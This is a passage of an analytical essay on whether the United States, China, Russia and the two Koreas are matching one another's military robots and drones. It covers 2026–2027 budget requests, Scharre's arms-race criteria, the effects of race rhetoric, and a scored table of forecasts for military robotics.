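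Hagel proposed the strategy because China and Russia had been modernising their forces while the United States fought in Iraq and Afghanistan. He was worried mainly about missiles, submarines and attacks on satellites and computer networks. The strategy was a reaction to rivals, but it did not match their weapons, because it answered missiles with robots.

Bob Work, Hagel's deputy and the strategy's main advocate, later cited rivals' robots as well. In December 2015 he said that China was investing heavily in autonomy and quoted Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's general staff, on robotic units that might one day fight independently. Gerasimov had written this in 2013 as a prediction, and Russia had no such unit. In May 2016 Work asked how the United States should respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" that decide faster, even if they decide badly. *Debunking the AI Arms Race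 Theory* (Scharre, 2021) quotes this remark as an example of a classic security dilemma, although the rival in it was hypothetical.

The Pentagon planned to spend about $18 billion on the Third Offset over five years, well under 1 per cent of its budget. One of the best-known projects to follow was Project Maven, which began in April 2017 and used software to find objects in drone video. It was first used to help analysts who had far more video than they could watch in the war against Islamic State, which had nothing comparable for the United States to match.

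### From Replicator to "drone dominance"

According to Defense One (2026), the Pentagon presented its 2023 Replicator programme, meant to field thousands of cheap drones, as a counter to China. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, wanted to overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and troops. Congress gave Replicator $200 million in the March 2024 spending bill, far less than Hicks had predicted earlier that month (Albon, 2024, *Replicator gets $200 million in newly released defense spending bill*). Money moved from other programmes brought Replicator's total for the 2024 budget year to about $500 million.

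Two orders in 2025 changed the United States' justification for its drone programmes. In June President Trump signed an executive order on "drone dominance" that was largely industrial policy, aimed at opening American airspace to more commercial drones, increasing exports and reducing dependence on foreign suppliers. In July Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, issued a memorandum that comes much closer to matching rivals' weapons. He wrote that adversaries were together producing millions of cheap drones a year while American units lacked them, and he removed rules that had slowed purchases. A programme worth about $1 billion followed that aims to buy hundreds of thousands of small attack drones by 2027.

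Late in 2025 the Pentagon folded Replicator into the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office within US Special Operations Command, according to DroneXL (2026). The DAWG received $225.9 million for the 2026 budget year. For 2027 the administration asked for up to $54.6 billion (DefenseScoop, *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*, 2026), 242 times as much. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) suggests this may be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

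Much of this increase comes from regrouping spending. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request consolidates "all unmanned efforts", including training and maintenance that other parts of the military would otherwise fund separately. Total requests for drones and defences against them give a fairer comparison. They rose from $16.5 billion for 2026 to about $74.6 billion for 2027, a factor of 4.5. ExecutiveGov calls the new total a tripling of 2026 spending, which implies a 2026 figure of about $25 billion.

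The *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, the administration's new name for the Defense Department, describes $53.6 billion for "Drone Dominance" as a multi-year investment and divides the money as follows.

| Purpose | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | 16.9 |
| Defences against drones | 14.4 |
| Supply sites, containers and transport | 13.5 |
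| Software that lets machines work together | 4.5 |
| Training, exercises and staff | 4.3 |

Less than a third of the money would buy uncrewed systems, and about a twelfth would go to software for coordinating them.

### Requested, approved and spent

By mid-November 2026 Congress had not approved the $53.6 billion. The administration wants Congress to approve it through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some spending with a simple majority. Breaking Defense (2026) called this a bet. Lawmakers had not yet advanced the necessary bill, according to UA.News' *US Senate subcommittee proposes $1.1 trillion for defense in 2027*.

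The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* summarises a draft bill that would fund part of the plan through the regular budget instead. The bill would add $3 billion for the DAWG and $2 billion for a task force on defence against drones, together about 9 per cent of the $53.6 billion. It was still only a proposal, and The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) reports that the government was operating on temporary funding until 11 December.

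The dispute is partly about how to provide the money. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee supports more money for drones but argues that manufacturers expand their factories only if they can expect orders every year. House appropriators called the administration's plan "risky and uncoordinated", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Congress could therefore feel pressure from rivals and still be reluctant to use reconciliation, but that reluctance limits how fast the Pentagon can respond. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that without the reconciliation bill "we just won't be able to buy as much or move as fast", according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make 'Tradeoffs' For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds*.

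Approved money can also go unused for months. A 2025 reconciliation law gave the Pentagon about $150 billion, and almost a year later it had committed only half, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. That figure covers all kinds of defence spending, so the Pentagon may have committed money for drones faster or slower.

### Whom the American documents cite

The budget documents give little sign that a rival's drones prompted the request. The Department of War justifies the drone spending by citing "lessons learned from recent conflicts" and doesn't name a rival. Its main reason for requesting a further $46 billion for AI computing infrastructure is that buying processors in small, disconnected batches is inefficient. The department's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) has a heading for deterring China, but the main items under it are $11.7 billion for forces in the Pacific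 and $2 billion for Taiwan, while the drone purchases come under rebuilding the military.

Lieutenant General Steven Whitney told DefenseScoop that the United States needed to learn from Ukraine's ability to fight drones with drones cheaply and in large numbers. Because Ukraine is a partner of the United States, this would not be a case of matching a rival's weapons.

The DAWG's director made the clearest reference to a rival when he told senators in March about Rubicon, a Russian unit that buys drones centrally, trains operators and develops tactics outside Russia's usual doctrine (Marks, 2026, *Statement by Major General Steven M. Marks*). He argued that Russia had gained its advantage by organising people around the technology, and presented the DAWG as a way for the United States to do the same. But he relied on open-source reporting, and the DAWG inherited its work from Replicator, which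 began a year before Rubicon existed. Rubicon therefore explains the argument for expanding the DAWG better than it explains the DAWG's origin. Hegseth has also announced a separate command for autonomous warfare, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, and that command would resemble Rubicon more closely.

The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Michael gave senators a mixture of reasons in May. He mentioned machines that could find mines in the Strait of Hormuz, a lesson from fighting Iran, and space-based interceptors that could stop Chinese hypersonic missiles. He also said that the United States led China in AI by six to 12 months and needed to stay ahead. Omohundro's first premise, that a military wants to be stronger than its adversary, predicts this attitude.

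### China's "intelligentized" warfare

Chinese military writers describe modern warfare as developing in stages. Mechanised war depended on engines and armour, and "informationised" war depends on sensors and networks. In the next stage, "intelligentised" war, AI would analyse information and speed up command while uncrewed systems did more of the fighting. Xi Jinping endorsed this direction at the Communist Party congress of October 2017.

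The timing is consistent with a response to the United States. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, found in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that Chinese officers had studied the Third Offset closely. Scharre cites one of their articles, by Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College, published on 18 March 2016, sixteen months after Hagel's announcement. But three days before the article appeared, Google-owned DeepMind's program AlphaGo had finished beating one of the world's best Go players. Chinese officers might well have become interested in AI after that match even without Hagel's announcement.

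China's official doctrine doesn't settle whether it is matching American robotic weapons. Its 2019 defence white paper accuses the United States of seeking absolute military superiority through new technology and says that intelligent warfare is on the horizon, but it doesn't identify an American robot that China wants to match. The underlying idea, that armies must adapt to whatever technology comes next, would make sense even without a particular rival.

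Purchase records are more informative than doctrine because they show what units chose to buy. Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University examined 343 Chinese military contracts for AI-related equipment from 2020, and estimated that the armed forces were spending at least $1.6 billion a year on such systems. The contracts included software for analysing intelligence, predicting equipment failures, electronic warfare and steering uncrewed vehicles. An army would want software that predicts equipment failures whatever its rivals were doing, so buying it is weak evidence of matching. Public records also leave out secret purchases, which probably include many of the weapons that would best show whether China is matching its rivals.

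Foreign observers know most about the weapons that China chooses to display. Its military parade in September 2025 included large uncrewed submarines, robotic ground vehicles and jet drones apparently meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. The United States is developing similar aircraft, but the first prototype in its current programme made its first flight only a week before the parade. Chinese engineers must have begun work on their drones before that flight, though they may have been responding to American plans that had been public for years.

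A weapon's appearance in a parade is also weak evidence that it has been fielded. The GJ-11, a stealthy attack drone, appeared in the parade of October 2019, but the air force did not release footage of it flying with crewed fighters until November 2025. Some may have entered service earlier in secret. Even so, a rival that assumed the drone was in service from its first parade could be wrong by years, and might hurry to match something China had not yet fielded. Sam Bresnick, also at Georgetown, found in 2024 that Chinese defence specialists had serious doubts about their own military's data, networks and ability to trust AI.

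### Russia's drone forces

Russia has most clearly matched Ukraine, copying its separate military branch for uncrewed systems in under two years. President Zelensky ordered the creation of Ukraine's branch in February 2024. Russia set up Rubicon that August, and in December its defence minister, Andrei Belousov, announced plans for a branch of drone forces. An officer in the new branch said in November 2025 that Russia had formed it.

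Russia's production targets also come from the war. In September 2024 Putin said that Russian forces had received about 140,000 drones in 2023 and that he wanted ten times as many in 2024. In April 2025 he claimed that they had received more than 1.5 million. Nobody outside the government can check these figures. Russia's need for drones at the front is enough to explain the target, without any rivalry with the United States.

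In March 2018 Putin unveiled several new nuclear weapons, including an uncrewed, nuclear-powered underwater vehicle later named Poseidon. He said that Russia had developed them because the United States had withdrawn in 2002 from the treaty limiting missile defences. A weapon that travels underwater avoids defences designed to stop missiles, so Poseidon fits the description of a deliberate response to an American programme unusually well. However, the announcement came sixteen years after the American withdrawal, which does not suggest that Russia hurried.

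### Two Koreas

Some of the best evidence of matching comes from the smaller rivalry between North and South Korea. Five North Korean drones entered South Korean airspace on 26 December 2022, and South Korean forces failed to shoot any down. President Yoon Suk Yeol said the next day that his government had already planned a drone unit and would now set it up as quickly as possible. The new command opened in September 2023. Yoon distinguished between wanting the unit and wanting it sooner because of a rival, which officials rarely do in the American, Chinese and Russian documents. However, setting up a military unit takes much less time than developing a weapon.

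North Korea has copied its rivals more literally, displaying two large drones in July 2023 that look almost identical to the American Global Hawk and Reaper. Observers can tell little from the drones' appearance about their engines, sensors or software.

### Matching and rhetoric compared

In the table, "matching" means a government wanted a weapon or unit because a rival had something similar. "Counter" means it wanted something to defeat or outweigh a different kind of strength that a rival had.

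| Announcement | Stated reason | Rival action cited | Money | Fielded or planned | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third Offset, US, November 2014 | Restore technological lead | Chinese and Russian modernisation | $18 billion planned over five years | Several projects, no single weapon | Counter, with rhetoric about robots |
| "Intelligentized" warfare, China, October 2017 | Prepare for the next form of war | US search for superiority, in 2019 white paper | At least $1.6 billion a year, on an outside estimate for 2020 | Some drones in service | Mostly rhetoric; partial matching plausible |
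| Poseidon, Russia, March 2018 | Preserve nuclear deterrent | US missile defences | Not published | Tests announced | Counter |
| Replicator, US, August 2023 | Offset Chinese numbers | Chinese ships, missiles and troops | About $500 million for 2024, of which $200 million in March 2024 bill | Fewer drones than planned | Counter |
| Drone command, South Korea, September 2023 | Respond to intrusions | Five North Korean drones | Not published separately | One command | Matching |
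| Drone forces, Russia, 2024–2025 | Win the war in Ukraine | Ukrainian drones | No reliable figure | 1.5 million drones in 2024, by Putin's count | Matching, under wartime need |
| Hegseth memorandum, US, July 2025 | Catch up in cheap drones | Adversaries' output of millions | About $1 billion for first programme | Hundreds of thousands planned by 2027 | Matching |
| 2027 budget request, US, April 2026 | Learn from recent conflicts | None in drone request; Rubicon in testimony | $53.6 billion requested; $5 billion added in Senate draft | None from this money yet | Some matching, much imitation of Ukraine |

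Few of these entries directly link any two of the three great powers. Ukraine's drone forces influenced Russia's, and both influenced American plans. There is less evidence that China and the United States are matching each other's robots than the speeches suggest, partly because China publishes so little.

### Is this an arms race?

Scharre argued in 2021 that military competition in AI was real but didn't amount to an arms race. He used Michael Wallace's definition, which requires abnormal growth in military spending by at least two states at once. The states must be roughly comparable, and the growth must come from competition between them rather than domestic pressures. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation normal, and put growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent and sometimes 20 to 25.

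Scharre thought that the United States and China might meet the other conditions for an arms race, but not the one on spending. Bloomberg Government estimated American spending on military AI research at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. Scharre held the same view in his October 2025 interview with Rodriguez. He put AI at roughly 1 per cent of the budget and described an "adoption competition" over which military could make better use of the technology.

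In a 2019 essay, Heather Roff objected that the phrase "arms race" "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". AI is a general-purpose technology, and Scharre agrees with her that it is more like electricity than a missile. Hospital software and missile guidance systems may use similar methods, so national AI spending would mostly cover things other than weapons. CEPA adds that the leading AI companies are not building weapons, and that there are enough statistics to choose from to make almost any country appear to be winning.

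Roff's objection works well against the phrase "AI arms race" but less well against "arms race in drones", because an uncrewed boat that carries explosives is a weapon, whatever else its software could do. The 2027 request contains both kinds of spending. The $16.9 billion for uncrewed systems would mostly buy military equipment, while the $46 billion for computing infrastructure could support anything from targeting to payroll.

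Scharre's critics could also reject Wallace's definition. In 1958 the political scientist Samuel Huntington distinguished between races in quantity, where states buy more of the same weapons, and races in quality, where they compete to introduce better ones. A race in quality need not raise total spending if new weapons replace old ones. A military could retire some crewed aircraft and spend the savings on drones to keep up with a rival, and Wallace's measure would not detect it. Scharre mentions that biologists also use "arms race" for predators and prey that keep adapting to each other. The contest between drones and jammers in Ukraine certainly fits that broader sense, and Scharre accepts that a contest over reaction speed might fit it too.

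### The 2026 figures under Scharre's definition

American military budgets have grown abnormally since Scharre wrote. The Department of War gives a total of $861.9 billion for 2025 and $1,009.1 billion for 2026, an increase of 17 per cent. The 2027 request is $1,450 billion, a further increase of 44 per cent. If Congress approves the regular budget but no new reconciliation money, the 2027 total will be $1,100 billion, and growth over the two years will average 13 per cent a year. Assuming 3 per cent inflation, that is just under 10 per cent a year in real terms, which is close to Wallace's threshold. The full request would raise average real growth to about 26 per cent a year, well above the threshold.

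The share going to AI depends even more on reconciliation. The Department of War requests $58.5 billion for AI and the command networks that use it, or 4 per cent of the total. Without the $46 billion for computing infrastructure, the remaining AI request would be about 1.1 per cent of the regular budget, close to the share Scharre gave in 2025. His argument that the sums are too small would still hold if Congress rejected the reconciliation request, but would look much weaker if the request were granted.

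An arms race also needs a second participant. China announced defence budget increases of 7.2 per cent in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, which are above Wallace's normal rate but below his threshold. However, China doesn't reveal all its military spending. SIPRI estimated that Russia's military spending rose by 38 per cent in 2024, far above the threshold, but the war in Ukraine explains that rise better than competition with the United States.

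Wallace's requirement about causes is just as hard to satisfy. The largest part of the $350 billion reconciliation request is $113.1 billion for the defence industry, including $48.7 billion for critical minerals, according to the Department of War. Another $36 billion, more than twice the sum for buying uncrewed systems, would go mainly to repairing barracks and other buildings. Some industrial spending responds to China's control of mineral supplies, but it also serves the administration's aim of bringing factories back to the United States. The Senate Appropriations Committee puts its own version of the budget at 3.22 per cent of the economy, well below the Cold War average.

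Spending in 2025 and 2026 doesn't yet overturn Scharre's verdict under his definition. The rise in American spending may now qualify, but evidence is still missing for a similar rise in China and a stronger link between the two countries' purchases.

### The effects of race talk

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then both at the University of Cambridge, argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even if no race exists, because it makes other countries feel insecure, encourages them to respond and makes cooperation seem naive. In a stag hunt, where each government will hold off only if it expects its rival to do the same, a minister who announces that the race has begun gives the other government reason to doubt that its rival will.

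Scharre similarly advises governments not to claim that there is an AI arms race, because a rival that believes the claim may shorten its testing. He would rather they publicised their safety procedures and spent visibly on testing, since a costly commitment is more believable than a statement.

American politicians have mostly ignored this advice. At a Democratic presidential debate in 2019, Andrew Yang said that the country was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China" (quoted in an essay republished by the Carnegie Endowment, 2019). A Lawfare article arguing that the race isn't real gives more recent examples. Vice President Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI, and Senator Ted Cruz cited the race to argue against regulating AI developers. When Hegseth ordered the military to adopt AI, he said that moving too slowly was a greater risk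 than "imperfect alignment", meaning systems that don't quite do what people intend.

There is only limited evidence that talk of an AI arms race increases spending. In 2018 the Pentagon official Michael Griffin spoke of a possible AI arms race, and in 2020 the Air Force's Will Roper warned of a "digital arms race with China", yet AI research remained a tiny part of the budget. The Pentagon explicitly justified Replicator by pointing to China, but the programme's 2024 funding was only about $500 million. The very large requests came only after Ukraine and Russia had shown what cheap drones could do, so battlefield evidence seems to have increased spending more than several years of talk about a race did.

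Talk of an arms race may affect rules more than budgets, because a legislator who believes in the race can oppose regulation immediately, without voting for new money. Avoiding the word "race" might not reassure anyone, however, since Chinese analysts can read American budgets themselves. Scharre also acknowledges that officials often use urgent language to speed up a slow bureaucracy at home, and foreigners hear it as a threat.

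The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, shows how hard it is to blame weakened testing on a rival. Four crashes during its development killed 30 people. Its developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline and did not mention a foreign competitor. The F-35 fighter was in development for 25 years before its first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight. Militaries can therefore skip tests even when a programme is years behind schedule and no rival is close behind.

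## Forecasts compared with outcomes for military robots

Most of the well-known forecasts that gave dates for robotic weapons entering service were too early. If rivalry had brought these weapons into service sooner than informed people expected, the forecast dates should often have been too late.

An official target with a deadline is scored as early if the military met it in full before the year named, on time if it did so after that year began but by the deadline, and late otherwise. A looser forecast, such as "about a decade", gets a margin of 30 per cent of the period it covers, so one made in 2014 for about 2024 is on time if the event came between 2021 and 2027. If the forecaster gave a range, the last date counts. A forecast that an army will field a weapon fails if engineers only built a prototype, but a forecast of what engineers will be able to build can succeed even if no army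 buys it. Omohundro's 2013 prediction of "very powerful autonomous systems" within a decade or so can't be scored, because he didn't say which systems would count.

### DARPA's answer to Japan

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason and understand ordinary language. Many Americans feared that Japan would take over the computer industry. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which cost about $1 billion over ten years. DARPA promised a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles.

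The driverless vehicle followed roads in trials, but shadows and changing light confused its vision software. Singer (2009) writes in *Military Robots and the Laws of War* that its motor-home shape also put generals off. DARPA gave up on it before the decade ended. In 2004 the agency offered a prize for driving about 140 miles across a desert without a driver, and the best entry covered less than eight miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course in 2005, twelve years after Strategic Computing was due to end, but they followed a supplied list of satellite-navigation points, which they would not have in enemy territory.

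DARPA's reaction to Japan's Fifth Generation project was not military matching, because Japan was an ally and wasn't building robotic weapons. The project fell well short of its aims, so DARPA had reacted to a competitor that looked stronger than it was, as Britain did in 1909. But DARPA's spending may still have sped up the development of driverless vehicles. Carnegie Mellon University, which had worked on them under DARPA's Strategic Computing program, built the vehicles that came second and third in DARPA's 2005 driverless race.

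### A third of the fleet

In 2000 Congress set a goal that a third of the aircraft for striking deep behind enemy lines should be uncrewed by 2010, and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. Remotely controlled machines would have met the goal, which did not depend on a rival having robots. Singer says Senator John Warner pushed for it mainly because he believed the public would no longer tolerate many casualties after the easy victory in the 1991 Gulf War.

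The military missed both dates by a wide margin. The Pentagon ended a joint Air Force and Navy project for uncrewed strike aircraft in 2006, and the Navy later chose to build an uncrewed tanker, the MQ-25, instead of a bomber. In 2009 the Pentagon cancelled the Army programme that was supposed to supply robotic ground vehicles. The number of armed Predator and Reaper drones grew quickly in those years, but these drones are slow and easy to shoot down over defended territory. In September 2026 the Air Force was still planning its first 500 drones to fight alongside crewed jets and hoped to have them by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026).

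### Robots in Iraq

Much simpler ground robots spread faster than anyone seems to have predicted. American forces invaded Iraq in 2003 with none. They had 150 by the end of 2004, 2,400 a year later and about 12,000 by the end of 2008, 80 times as many as four years earlier.

The American military bought far more robots during the war because of roadside bombs. Insurgents were making nearly 2,000 attacks a month with them at the peak in 2006, and the bombs caused 40 per cent of American troop deaths. A bomb-disposal team could send a PackBot, a tracked robot about the size of a lawn mower, to inspect a bomb with its camera and take it apart with a gripper. The insurgents had no robots, so the Americans were not matching a rival's weapons. Most of the inventing had also happened before the war. PackBot came out of a 1998 DARPA contract, and its main competitor, Talon, had been on the market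 since 2000.

Insurgents' home-made bombs led the United States to send many robots to Iraq, but during the Cold War the threat from the Soviet Union's enormous army did not prevent the US Army from cancelling its Aquila drone. In 1979 the Army began developing Aquila, a small drone that would circle over the front and report on enemy forces. It planned to buy 780 for $560 million. It then asked for night vision, a laser to mark targets, protection from ground fire and secure communications. Each addition made the drone heavier, easier to hit or worse at sending pictures. By 1987 the Army had spent over $1 billion on a few prototypes, and it cancelled the programme. The Navy meanwhile bought the Pioneer, an almost identical drone, second-hand from Israel, which had been using drones successfully.

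### Robots that fight alone

In 2009 the security scholar Armin Krishnan suggested that robots could largely replace human soldiers on the battlefield in one or two decades. They had not done so by 2019, and even in Ukraine both armies still need soldiers to hold ground and pilots to fly most of the drones. Krishnan's later date, 2029, is three years away, and armies would have to change a great deal by then for his forecast to come true.

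General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the US military, said in 2016 that the United States was about a decade away from the technology for a robot that could decide by itself whom to kill and when, but had no intention of building one. *The Pentagon’s ‘Terminator Conundrum’* (2016), Transcend Media Service's repost of a New York Times article of 25 October, reports his estimate and describes a test on Cape Cod in which an ordinary drone with DARPA's software found men carrying replica rifles in a mock village. On one pass, the drone had difficulty distinguishing a minaret from an armed man.

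Whether Selva's forecast was right depends on how well the robot must choose its targets. Software can already detect a person and steer a drone into them, so a crude version of Selva's robot probably arrived on time or early. A robot that can reliably tell soldiers from civilians is much harder to build, and Kate Bondar said Ukrainian software could not do this. With a 30 per cent margin on the timing, Selva's forecast would still count as correct if such a robot arrived by 2029.

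### Replicator's deadline

Replicator had a named rival, a rough number and a deadline, so it is easier to check than most promises. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks promised to field cheap autonomous systems in "multiple thousands, in multiple domains, within the next 18-to-24 months", as quoted in *DOD's Replicator Program* (Greenwalt, 2023). That October Greenwalt, a specialist in military purchasing, warned Congress that the Pentagon's purchasing system could not meet such a schedule except in very limited circumstances. In December 2024 the deputy director of the unit running the programme still expected thousands of systems by July 2025, according to *Replicator 'on Track' to Field Thousands of Cheap Drones Within Months* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

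By that summer the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of drones, according to a former official cited in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). The Pentagon keeps the exact number secret, The Washington Times (2025) reports. T. S. Allen, who had directed the first phase, said his team had supplied "hundreds of drones to warfighters" and had thousands more on contract (DefenseScoop, *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative*, 2025). If those thousands arrived within the next few months, Replicator would count as on time under a more lenient rule. But its first phase included models already in production, such as the Switchblade 600, a drone that circles and then dives onto its target, and these should have been easier to field than a new invention.

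Hegseth's drone programme, which set even larger targets, gave the Army until the end of September 2026 to equip every squad with small attack drones. According to MeriTalk's *Army Moves to Equip Every Squad With Small Drones*, two weeks before the deadline the Army had fielded 10,000 and was fielding another 30,000, which it considered enough. But it had not yet qualified pilots in every squad, so the drones may have arrived on time without enough people to fly them.

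The same programme aims to field more than 200,000 drones by 2027. It had ordered 30,000 by June 2026 (dpa-AFX, *War Department Buys 30000 Drones, Ordering 60,000 More*), and in September the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 more (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). The ordered and planned drones together come to less than half the target.

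Delivery figures can also mislead when they count attack drones together with defences against drones. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* reports that American forces in the Middle East received about 1,300 attack drones and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems in 2026.

### Surprises from software

In 2014 Rémi Coulom, the author of one of the strongest programs for the board game Go, guessed that computers might need another ten years to beat the best human players. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which no military had asked for, beat one of them less than two years later. Later in 2016, Bob Work told The New York Times that much of the progress in AI was commercial, so competitors would be able to use it "in ways that surprise us".

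In August 2020 a program from a small company, Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five rounds of a simulated air combat contest run by DARPA. The program had an unfair advantage, because the simulator gave it the exact position of its opponent. The next month Mark Esper, then defense secretary, said a contest between real aircraft would follow in 2024. It took place in September 2023, when software flew a modified F-16 against another F-16 with a human pilot. Two safety pilots sat in the modified aircraft throughout, and officials did not say who won. DARPA had beaten the announced date, but the test was an experiment, still far from a weapon in service.

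### The scores

| Forecast or target | Made | Due | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless Army vehicle, Strategic Computing | 1983 | About 1993 | Vehicles crossed a desert course in 2005 | Late |
| A third of deep-strike aircraft uncrewed | 2000 | 2010 | None publicly known in service | Late |
| A third of ground combat vehicles uncrewed | 2000 | 2015 | Only small numbers on trial | Late |
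| Robots largely replace soldiers (Krishnan) | 2009 | 2019–2029 | Armies still depend on soldiers | Not yet due |
| Program beats the best Go players (Coulom) | 2014 | About 2024 | AlphaGo won in 2016 | Early |
| Technology for an independent armed robot (Selva) | 2016 | About 2026 | Crude versions possible | Not yet due |
| AI dogfight in real aircraft (Esper) | 2020 | 2024 | Held in September 2023 | Early |
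| Thousands of Replicator systems | 2023 | August 2025 | Hundreds fielded | Late |
| Attack drones for every squad | 2025 | September 2026 | Drones nearly all supplied; pilots still in training | Perhaps on time for drones, late for pilots |
| More than 200,000 small attack drones | By 2026 | 2027 | About 90,000 ordered or planned | Not yet due |
| 500 drones to accompany crewed jets | 2026 | 2032 | First models chosen | Not yet due |

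The robots in Iraq have no score because there was no dated forecast to compare them with.

### Larger studies of forecasts

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a much better record. Kott and Perconti, of the US Army's research laboratory, collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about land warfare technology in 2020. Their sources included official studies, a magazine article and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists rated the forecasts on a scale from 0 (wrong) to 1 (entirely right), and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, computing and communications averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65.

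But Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as right if anyone in the world had built a working system and qualified it through tests, offered it for sale or used it experimentally. They deliberately ignored how widely armies had fielded it. Most of their experts therefore rated "a tank (or gun, or mortar) will operate unmanned" as entirely right, although the US Army had fallen far short of Congress's goal for uncrewed combat vehicles. The experts' rating is reasonable, and so is the judgement that the Army fell short, because a military can take a long time to field something that engineers already know how to build.

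Some of the forecasts were also easy. One was that the military would use computers widely on the battlefield, which it had already done in the 1991 Gulf War. The nine forecasts about direct-fire weapons included two contradictory pairs, one on whether aircraft would carry powerful lasers and a similar one on electromagnetic guns. At most seven of the nine could therefore be entirely right, which partly explains why this group had the lowest average, 0.50.

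An earlier study by Fye and colleagues, which Kott and Perconti summarise, found that only 14 per cent of technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were successful. Fye required the event to happen near the predicted year, within the 30 per cent margin adopted here. If a forecaster predicted in 1995 that a robot would exist in 2020, and it appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as right because the robot existed by 2020, but Fye would count it as wrong because the robot came before the margin began in mid-2012. Kott and Perconti's average therefore can't show whether a race sped anything up, since a robot that arrived fifteen years early gets the same score as one that arrived on time. They also didn't count technologies that nobody had predicted, which would include the biggest surprises.

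Forecasts have tended to be more accurate for information technology than for physical equipment. Those made in 1967 for the year 2000 were about 80 per cent right for computers and communications, but less than half right in other fields. A military robot needs both, so software that can fly a jet may arrive earlier than forecast, years before a suitable aircraft is ready.

### What delays fielding

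Major American weapons now take more than 12 years on average to deliver, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. The headline of Military Times' *Pentagon’s top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) wrongly presents this total as a delay. The MQ-25 tanker drone is two and a half years late. The Pentagon has a faster route meant to produce a usable weapon within two to five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 relied on immature technology. A GAO director said this was why the route had not delivered weapons faster. Wanting a weapon quickly can therefore lead a military to set a schedule its engineers can't meet.

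Drones that work individually may still not work together. Haqqin.az's *Пентагон провалил программу для сдерживания Китая*, a Russian-language summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says that some of Replicator's systems were unreliable or too expensive, and that the Pentagon struggled to write software that could control drones from many manufacturers. The Congressional Research Service adds that drones for a war in the Pacific need long range and must cope with bad weather, so a model that suits Ukraine may be of little use in the Pacific.

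Soldiers also have to learn to operate drones while an enemy jams their radio links. To practice this at home, the US Army has to coordinate with civilian aviation officials and others who share the airwaves. Doctrine, facilities and leadership, among other things, also have to change before a unit can fully use a new technology, according to Harvard's Belfer Center. The Pentagon doesn't expect its new command for autonomous warfare to be operational until October 2027, according to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026).

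In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023), Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war, argues that the deeper obstacle is the nature of war. Machine learning uses patterns in past data to fill in missing information. It works well in business because companies have plenty of data, stable rules and broad agreement about what they want. Wars are rare, so there is less data to learn from, and enemies deliberately change their behaviour. People on the same side also disagree about the aim. As AI makes prediction easier, good data and human judgement become more valuable, and armies have to reorganise to supply them. Lindsay suggests that war at machine speed will always seem about ten years away.

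An older case supports him. In 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles automatically. He argued that programmers could not know in advance what the enemy's missiles and decoys would look like, and that nobody could test the software realistically before the one battle in which it had to work. He did not expect twenty years of research to change this, and Lindsay thinks even that estimate was too short.

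The argument is weaker for narrow tasks, as Lindsay partly accepts. He lists eight conditions that favour automation, taken from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. They include clear inputs and outputs, quick feedback, tolerance of mistakes and a task that doesn't change too fast. Steering a cheap drone into a vehicle that a pilot has already chosen meets most of these conditions, while deciding whether to attack a town meets very few. A dogfight in a simulator is close to ideal, because the program can practise any number of times and the result is always clear. Better AI may need less data and handle more of the judgement, but people will still have to approve budgets and train squads.

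### Did rivals make the difference?

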